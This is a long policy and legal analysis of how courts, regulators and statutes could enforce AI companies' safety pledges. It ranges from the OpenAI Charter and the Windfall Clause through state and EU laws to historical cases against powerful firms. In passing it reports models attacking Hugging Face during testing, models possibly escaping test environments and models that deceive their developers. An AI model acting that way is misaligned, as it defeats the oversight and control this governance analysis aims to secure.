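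A court may enforce a promise even if nothing was given in exchange, provided that someone reasonably relied on it and breaking it would be unjust. Lawyers call this promissory estoppel. General Motors won tax breaks for a plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, while talking about keeping jobs there, and later decided to move the work to Texas. In February 1993, a judge ordered the company to keep the work in Ypsilanti. An appeals court reversed the order six months later, holding that the company had expressed hopes, not made a promise, and that the township should have known this.

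### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

The OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles, addresses the danger of a race in the late stages of AGI development. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements".

Those last words make a contract claim very difficult. OpenAI asks for nothing in return and postpones the terms, so a rival has no complete offer to accept. A rival that came close to AGI would also have been trying to build it regardless of the pledge.

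The trigger is vague too. OpenAI suggests that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it doesn't say who would estimate the chance. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and people could disagree for years about how close anyone is to that. OpenAI could also argue that the rival isn't safety-conscious, or that OpenAI itself is closer. Not For Private Gain reports that Sam Altman said in 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, no rival would get there "before we do". The promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it would not restrain the company if the company took a decisive lead.

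A rival would have a stronger claim for promissory estoppel if, for example, it had shared valuable research because it expected OpenAI's help. An employee who had turned down a better-paid job because of the promise could try the same argument. But a court would probably award either of them only what they had lost by relying on the promise. Judges rarely order people to work together, and an agreement between two leading competitors to stop competing could break antitrust law.

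State attorneys general have a better argument under the restructuring agreements. In the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that its for-profit company "will publish" the OpenAI Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". OpenAI would clearly breach this term by taking the Charter down, but it is less clear whether it must also follow the Charter. California could rely on the words "will use", while OpenAI could reply that it promised only publication. The memorandum doesn't list changes to the OpenAI Charter among those that need the nonprofit's approval or advance notice to the state.

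Delaware's wording is stronger. Its conditions include that the company carry out its mission "using the principles" in the OpenAI Charter (Delaware News, 2025). Not For Private Gain interprets the two agreements together as requiring the company to adopt those principles. That interpretation seems right for Delaware, but a judge would still have to decide what the vague promise required. A rival probably couldn't bring the case, because the California terms apply only to the parties and courts are wary under *Martinez* of outsiders who sue on government contracts.

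OpenAI may no longer intend to keep the promise. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles had dropped the commitment to step aside. Altman had written that month that the answer to AGI's "ring of power" was to share the technology broadly so that nobody held the ring. Yet the old OpenAI Charter was still online in September with the promise intact, and OpenAI had said little publicly about how it regarded the document. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had presented the promise and the cap on investors' returns as two ways the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome, but the company has since removed the cap.

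### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a pledge that would avoid several of these problems. Before an AI company had a serious prospect of earning extreme profits, it would sign a binding agreement to donate part of any it made. The other parties would be "distributors", organizations that would spend the money for the public good. Each distributor would therefore have a clear right to sue.

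The amount owed would depend on the company's annual profit as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Amount owed |
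|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000 billion** | **$488.12 billion** |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit. No AI developer earns close to enough to owe that share. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, payments would start at an annual profit of about $120 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026 is $68 billion, so it would owe nothing even if it had no costs.

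Directors who signed the clause would probably not breach their duties to shareholders, because American courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that a company with a 1% chance of the $5 trillion outcome would take on an expected cost of about $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They also compared the clause to stock options, which can cost a company little when it grants them and be worth billions later.

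A promise to make a gift usually isn't an enforceable contract because it lacks consideration, meaning something given in return, although American courts often stretch the rules to enforce pledges to charities. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student about English law, advises giving the company something in return for its pledge. Otherwise an English court won't grant specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires.

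The main risk described in the post is that a laboratory that has signed the clause could sell a nearly finished system to an outside buyer for a lump sum just before the windfall. The distributor could sue for its share of the lost profits, but English judges award nothing for losses they consider "remote speculation", and a claim that a laboratory was about to earn 1% of world output might sound like that until it happened. They also wouldn't undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. If the laboratory kept the contract, it would certainly have to pay perhaps 10% of its future profits, whereas if it broke the contract, it would face only a modest chance of having to pay as much or less after a lawsuit, so it might well choose to break it.

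This objection is weaker once the profits have arrived. If a company had earned $5 trillion and refused to pay, the distributor would be claiming a debt of a known size, so the judge wouldn't have to forecast anything. For earlier breaches, the contract could let a panel of experts set the damages, though the company would push for experts who doubted that a windfall was likely.

The post also suggests promising shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order the transfer of unique shares. A company that hands over the shares at the start avoids much of the enforcement problem. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Once the fund owns the stock, it won't need to sue to benefit from the company's growth.

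O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that companies might evade the clause through contractual loopholes or clever accounting, or openly refuse to pay. They thought careful drafting, monitoring and enforcement could reduce evasion. Their design also requires small payments as a company approaches windfall profits, which would test the arrangement before large sums were due. They did not think the clause alone could stop a company that deliberately defied its legal commitments.

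Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more optimistic that companies would be willing to take part. In their model of an AI race, companies often gain from joining, and they rarely want to withdraw even after learning one another's capabilities. But a company that wins the race may no longer have the reasons it had to keep its promise while competing.

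The company in the $5 trillion example would earn about 1.9% of world output. Its government could still seize its bank accounts, so a court could probably collect the $488 billion. The 50% rate begins only above 10% of world output, and a company that large would owe the most and might be best able to refuse to pay.

### Deception and securities fraud

A company that never made a binding promise can still break the law by misleading people about its conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, and it doesn't have to show that anyone had a contract.

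The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC's strongest claim would concern a specific statement about current practice. If a company falsely told business customers that it monitored every test of a dangerous model, the FTC could check the statement against internal records. The stop-and-assist promise would be a weak basis for a claim, because few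 people choose a chatbot based on what its maker would do for a rival.

The FTC can also use its power over deception against measures that other officials want. In July 2026 it proposed a policy that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Under this policy, a company could face a federal deception claim for following a state's law. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the proposal to the agency's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress curbed the agency's powers.

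State consumer laws are another way to enforce public pledges. Florida sued OpenAI for deceptive practices in June 2026, as Not For Private Gain notes, and California's November lawsuit also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. These laws can cover a company's statements about its ethics as well as its products. In the 1990s, Nike publicly defended working conditions at its Asian suppliers, and the activist Marc Kasky sued it for false advertising. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2002, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. In 2004, California voters barred private plaintiffs from suing under these laws unless they had lost money or property. A ChatGPT subscriber who paid because of a false safety claim might qualify, but someone who was only worried about AI would not.

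Investors gain similar rights when a company sells shares to the public. They can sue over false statements that affected the share price, but courts dismiss suits based on vague ideals. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, and Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the company's chief executive violated its ethics code. The court held that the code expressed aspirations and didn't guarantee that everyone would follow it.

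Anthropic's shareholders would have a better case if the company had described a particular safeguard that didn't exist. They would generally also need to show that they lost money when the truth came out. If a company gained a decisive lead by secretly skipping its safety tests, its share price might rise sharply, leaving investors with no loss to recover.

### When a safety framework becomes a legal duty

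A legislature can require companies to follow their own safety policies. Under California's SB 53, large AI developers can face penalties for breaking the safety frameworks they publish, and the state doesn't have to prove that a customer or investor was misled. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim.

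The drawback is that a company writing its own legal duty has a reason to promise less. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down" and points to these differences:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
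|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a "critical" level of capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside evaluation | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | Assesses threats, capability thresholds and safeguards | No such responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

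The last difference matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

OpenAI's lawyers may have been cautious about promising anything the company couldn't guarantee, and the stricter document remains in effect. OpenAI paused some work on Astra, then unreleased, as the model approached the critical level for cyberattacks. The Preparedness Framework may have legal force too, since OpenAI could be liable for deception if it falsely told customers that it followed the policy.

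But the stricter policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also had a gap, because it contained no safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025 and planned to add those safeguards before any model reached that level. By early September 2026, the company had designated Astra as critical for cyberattacks without adding them. It announced new protections for Astra separately and said it would revise the framework. At that point, a state official would have had no critical-level safeguards in the framework to enforce.

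### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed a two-page accord on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

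Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A signed accord looks more like a contract than a pledge on a web page does, but Trump's description suggests that the signers did not intend to create legal obligations. The reported terms also include no penalties and no payment or other benefit from the government in return. The signers agreed, though, that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

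The original accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that still calls the accord "nonbinding".

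These deadlines are easy to meet. A company could meet the December one by hiring a friendly auditor with a narrow assignment, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If a company missed even this deadline, that would be strong evidence against relying on voluntary pledges. Meeting it would show little about whether the company would keep a harder pledge, such as one that required it to hold back a profitable model for months while it fixed a flaw an auditor had found.

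The government could press a company that backed out of a pledge by withholding contracts or proposing legislation. The president may be reluctant to do either, however. The Straits Times reports that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, in 2025. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. Public concern gives the president a reason to act, though. In a September 2026 poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

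The accord could have indirect legal effect through what companies say about it. If Anthropic told investors that an auditor had approved its controls when the auditor hadn't, shareholders could sue over the false statement, and the FTC could act if the company had told customers the same thing. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so the agency should at least know what the companies promised. But openly leaving the accord would not give shareholders or the FTC such a claim, because it would not deceive anyone.

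## Statutes, penalties and the power to change the law

Three American states and the European Union have passed statutes for developers of the most advanced AI. A company can't withdraw from a statute as it can from a voluntary pledge, but it may find the penalty small enough to accept, or persuade legislators to change the law.

### What the statutes require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three share a template. They cover frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

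*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires such a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. From 2028, Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other.

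None of these laws prohibits a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but, unlike a licensing law, gives officials no power to refuse it on safety grounds.

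The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage), and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI may have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company.

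The EU AI Act goes further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, inspect general-purpose models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Under *Article 93* of the Act, it can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The table compares the maximum fines with Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

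| Law | In force | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 |
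| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines since August 2, 2026 | European Commission | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days, if revenue is steady |

In New York and Illinois, a company that fails to file its disclosure statement can also be fined $1,000 a day, an amount Anthropic earns in about half a second.

### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of enforcement multiplied by the fine exceeds the gain from breaking the law. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968.

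Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size could make an extra $100 million, less than 2% of its monthly revenue, by skipping a month of tests that its framework requires. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so if the developer had a 50% chance of paying it, the expected cost would be $500,000. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter the developer. Better detection wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer that was sure to be fined $1 million would still gain $99 million. California could multiply the fine by finding many violations, but it would need more than 200 at the same odds, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them.

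A fine based on revenue works much better in this example. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its current level for a year, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion, and a 5% chance of paying it would roughly cancel the gain. But the European Commission's *Article 101* bases the cap on revenue from the previous financial year. If a company's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, as Anthropic's quarterly revenue recently did, the cap would equal 0.25% of its current annual revenue, or about one day's worth.

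Even a fine that kept pace with revenue would fail to deter a company if the gain from breaking the law were large enough. If skipping the tests gave the company a lead worth $1 trillion, a $2 billion fine would cost it 0.2% of the gain, even if the fine were certain to be imposed. A fine large enough to deter the company might exceed everything it owned before it gained that lead.

The chance of enforcement is also hard to raise, because regulators rely on companies for information. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter warning that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

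The Commission does have ways to check. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that it can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers. The office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organizations. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, the Commission may have little authority over a model until its developer sells it in Europe.

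### Remedies that don't depend on wealth

Before its share offering, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, enough to pay California's maximum fine 131,000 times. An injunction avoids this problem because it requires even a rich defendant to change its conduct.

SB 53 lets employees who assess catastrophic risks seek a quick injunction if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The attorney general can seek only fines under the Act for breaches of its safety rules. An engineer dismissed for warning about a release could therefore get a court order under the Act more easily than the state could get one to stop the release. The attorney general could try seeking an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law instead. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reported that courts could issue injunctions under New York's RAISE Act. The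 amended act's section on violations mentions only fines, but the state's attorney general can separately seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

Contempt fines that grow daily can hurt even a very rich defendant. In 2023, a federal judge fined Twitter for delay in handing over records from Donald Trump's account. The fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, and Twitter complied after the total reached $350,000. On the same schedule, the fine for the twentieth day alone would be about $26 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue for a quarter. An appeals court might reduce a fine that large, but few companies would want to rely on that.

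Executives can't use company money to avoid prison. The three state laws impose only civil penalties, but legislators could make serious breaches a crime. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem and hadn't done so. A similar rule for AI, with prison terms, would make it harder for executives to leave dangerous decisions to their staff. The US president could pardon executives for federal crimes, but not for state ones.

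Dissolving the company might not remove the danger. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. The court would then have to decide what happens to the company's models, chips and contracts. If a rival or the federal government bought them, the buyer would gain the AI advantage.

### Orders to suppliers

A court can also put pressure on the companies that a developer depends on. A federal injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant violate it. If a judge had forbidden a training run, a cloud company that knew of the order and kept renting out chips for the run could itself be in contempt. An electricity company that merely kept the power on might not count as helping, so a statute would be a safer basis for cutting off the power.

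In *The Closing Window*, a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) explains why suppliers are a promising target. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and they rely on a handful of companies for memory and manufacturing equipment. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and officials could hardly miss a facility that large.

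Once trained, a model can run on only a few chips. The weights of the top open models (the numbers that store what a model has learned) take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An order to suppliers could therefore stop the next training run much more easily than it could stop a company from using a model it already had. If that model could do AI research by itself, the company might keep improving its methods on hardware that nobody was monitoring.

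Suppliers may also have reasons to resist. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and would lose money if a court shut down its projects, though defying the court would put their much larger businesses at risk. Google would be harder to cut off because it designs its own chips and runs its own data centers. It still needs factories to make the chips, but many are in Taiwan, beyond the direct reach of an American judge. The federal government could pressure those factories through export controls because they use American technology.

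Barnett recommends that governments prepare by keeping the chip industry concentrated and requiring new chips to confirm their location in order to function. These measures would make a later court order more likely to work, though they wouldn't stop any training now.

### How companies can change the law

A company that dislikes a statute can obey it, break it or try to change it, most obviously by lobbying. New York's legislature originally wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and $30 million for later ones, but the final version cut both by 90%. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the law also lost provisions for outside audits and whistleblowers. Barnett expects companies to use AI to influence public opinion too, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently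 paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

Congress could override state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, the leading laboratories would have undergone audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

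Federal law could also be stricter than the state laws it replaced. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, which no state can do under the three statutes. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Anthropic earns $250,000 in about two minutes. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

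A company that is useful to the federal government may not need new legislation to avoid some of SB 53's requirements. The act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. If the Pentagon bought a model under a contract that forbade any public mention of the model's risks, the developer could argue that it no longer had to publish its risk assessment. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activities of the federal government.

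Relocating is less useful for escaping a law while a company needs customers where that law applies. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates there, and Europe's covers foreign companies that sell there. A developer could move its headquarters to Texas or Dubai and still have to obey both, unless it gave up those markets. The constraint would be weaker for a developer that kept its best model to itself and used it to trade shares or design drugs, because it could operate somewhere with lenient laws and sell only the results elsewhere.

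The law can also fall behind without anyone lobbying against it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, if a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today, an equally able model would take 10^26 a year later and would not exceed the states' threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but legislators would have to pass them.

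### Laws passed despite industry opposition

AI companies don't control legislatures yet. Illinois passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to the blog anintent, which cites NBC News. New York enacted its law soon after President Trump ordered his administration to challenge such laws. Voters may also be pushing for AI regulation. Uuk cites a report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concern about AI and data centers.

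The Illinois vote is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Particle News reports that trade groups criticized the bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The legislature overruled part of the industry with the support of the companies that have the most advanced models. Those companies may have believed in the bill, but it also placed little burden on them. A better test would be a law that all the leading developers opposed, with penalties large enough to change their plans.

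Barnett rates company influence as reversible, because a later government can resist lobbying that an earlier one accepted. He also calls weak deterrence reversible, though he is writing about enforcement between countries. He thinks society's dependence on AI, which could make officials reluctant to shut down a developer, would be difficult to reverse. He also expects dependence and company influence to worsen each other.

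Barnett rates progress in algorithms and the creation of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. A court could order a company to delete such a model, but nobody knows how to verify that the company has destroyed every copy. Lobbying that delayed a law by two years could therefore do permanent damage, even if the next legislature passed it. Barnett's ratings are judgments, and he admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so he argues that governments should act early.

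### When antitrust law discourages a slowdown

Law can also make restraint harder. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders illegally colluded by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and plaintiffs who win damages receive three times their loss. But similar public statements by several executives do not by themselves prove an agreement. The subscribers would have a better case if the executives had made their offers conditional, for example by promising to pause if their rivals did. The subscribers would also have to show that the supposed agreement caused them a loss, which may be hard if the companies never slowed down.

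If the companies did agree to pause, safety would be a poor defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to prevent unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because a race was unsafe would make much the same argument.

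Even a failed lawsuit can discourage AI companies from discussing safety with each other, because they must pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce published a survey in which most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

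Antitrust law lets companies jointly ask Congress to require a slowdown, because the law protects lobbying even by competitors. It also lets any company pause on its own, which is easiest with a decisive lead. Antitrust law would therefore be an obstacle mainly before anyone had gained such a lead.

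## How courts and legislatures have fared against very powerful companies

No court has tried to restrain a company with a decisive AI advantage, so the closest evidence comes from governments' attempts to restrain companies that were powerful in other ways. The English East India Company governed territory and had its own army. Standard Oil, AT&T, Microsoft, Google and Meta had money, customers and lawyers but no army, so their cases test whether the law can restrain a company that dominates its market but can't use force to resist the law.

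### The East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. From 1765 it collected taxes in Bengal, and by 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army according to the historian William Dalrymple.

Parliament first gained real power over the East India Company in 1772, when the Company nearly went bankrupt and asked for a government loan. Parliament approved £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which required the directors to show ministers their letters from India about government and revenue. The act also created a governor-general for Bengal and a Supreme Court in Calcutta, with judges appointed by the Crown. But a letter took about six months to reach London, so ministers usually learned of a decision long after the Company had carried it out.

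In 1779 the new court ordered the seizure of property belonging to the raja of Cossijurah, a landholder whom a creditor had sued. The governor-general and his council believed, on reasonable legal grounds, that the court had no authority over the raja, but they settled the question by sending troops to arrest the sheriff's men. The judges jailed the Company's attorney for contempt, but the council members refused to appear. In 1781 Parliament largely took the Company's side and narrowed the court's jurisdiction.

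The Company also had allies in Parliament, since many members owned its shares. In 1783 it campaigned against a bill that would have put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The House of Commons passed the bill, but the House of Lords rejected it under pressure from the king. A milder act in 1784 gave a government Board of Control power over the Company's political and military affairs but left trade and most appointments to the directors.

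Punishing individuals worked badly. The Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for corruption and abuse of power. His trial in the House of Lords opened in February 1788 and ended in April 1795, ten years after he left office. The Lords acquitted him on every charge. The cost of his defense nearly ruined him, but the Company gave him a pension.

Parliament did much better when the Company needed something from it. The Company's charter ran out about every twenty years, and Parliament attached new conditions to each renewal. It ended the Company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading altogether in 1833. After a rebellion among the Company's Indian soldiers in 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown. The directors protested but obeyed, since they lived in London, where their soldiers couldn't help them.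 The takeover came 85 years after the first act, and it transferred power over India to the British government, not to Indians.

### Standard Oil and AT&T

Standard Oil refined around 90% of America's oil at the end of the nineteenth century. In 1892 Ohio's Supreme Court ordered the group's Ohio company to leave the trust that held the business together. Standard Oil stalled for years, then regrouped in 1899 under a holding company in New Jersey, which had loosened its corporate law.

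The federal government had more success because Standard Oil couldn't escape it by changing states. The Justice Department sued in November 1906 under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, and the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up the company in May 1911. Standard Oil obeyed and split into 34 businesses within months. John D. Rockefeller kept about a quarter of the shares in each and became even richer as the share prices rose. The breakup had less effect than it might have, because the successors were slow to compete with one another and newer rivals had already cut Standard Oil's market share to about two-thirds.

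AT&T is a better test of whether the law can constrain a company that the state relies on. It ran most of the country's telephone network, built its own equipment and had about a million employees. When the Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate the factories from the network, the Defense Department supported AT&T, which was doing important weapons work. A weak settlement in 1956 let the company keep the factories.

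The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974. In 1981 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged it to drop the case because the armed forces needed a unified network, but this time the head of the antitrust division, William Baxter, refused. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and it did so two years later. It had been losing ground at trial, but the deal also let it enter the computer business, which the 1956 settlement had kept it out of. The military's dependence on AT&T shielded the company in the first case but not in the second. Whether large defense contracts would shield an AI developer could likewise depend heavily on which officials were in office.

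### Microsoft

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers when the Justice Department and a group of states sued in May 1998. They accused the company of illegally crushing Netscape, whose web browser might have made Windows less important. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson agreed and in June 2000 ordered Microsoft to split in two.

A year later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the breakup. Jackson had held no proper hearing on remedies and had spoken secretly to reporters about the case. The judges also worried about the pace of litigation, writing that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". In November 2001 Microsoft settled with the Justice Department, agreeing to share technical information and stop punishing computer makers that promoted rival software.

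Microsoft mostly complied with the final order, but by then Netscape had lost most of its users and AOL had bought it. Some people in the industry think the case made Microsoft cautious enough to leave room for Google. If so, the lawsuit may have restrained Microsoft more than the order did, though nobody can know what the company would have done without it.

### Google and Meta

Google came to dominate search partly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine on phones and browsers. According to the Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), Google received nearly 90% of American search queries in 2020 and paid its partners $26.3 billion in 2021. The department sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising.

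Mehta's remedies were much milder than the government wanted. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified rivals, and to supply them with search results and text ads for five years. But he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying to be the default search engine as long as the deals weren't exclusive. He accepted that banning these payments could stimulate competition, but decided against it mainly because phone makers and browser companies would lose income. He added that generative AI companies were now better placed to compete with Google.

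The Justice Department objects that under this reasoning "the most successful monopolists could often be subject to the weakest remedies". An AI developer could benefit in the same way. If hospitals and banks depended on its models, a judge asked to shut the models down would have to consider the harm to patients and account holders.

Google also made evidence harder to get. It systematically destroyed employees' internal messages, including for several years after it received notice to preserve them, and trained staff not to create "bad" evidence. The government still won, helped by contracts that Google couldn't hide because Apple and others had copies.

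Google has obeyed the court so far while contesting nearly everything. It argues on appeal that Judge Mehta applied the wrong legal standard at almost every stage (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, 2026). In October 2026 it was still objecting that enforcers wanted more than his order required (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides have appealed and asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

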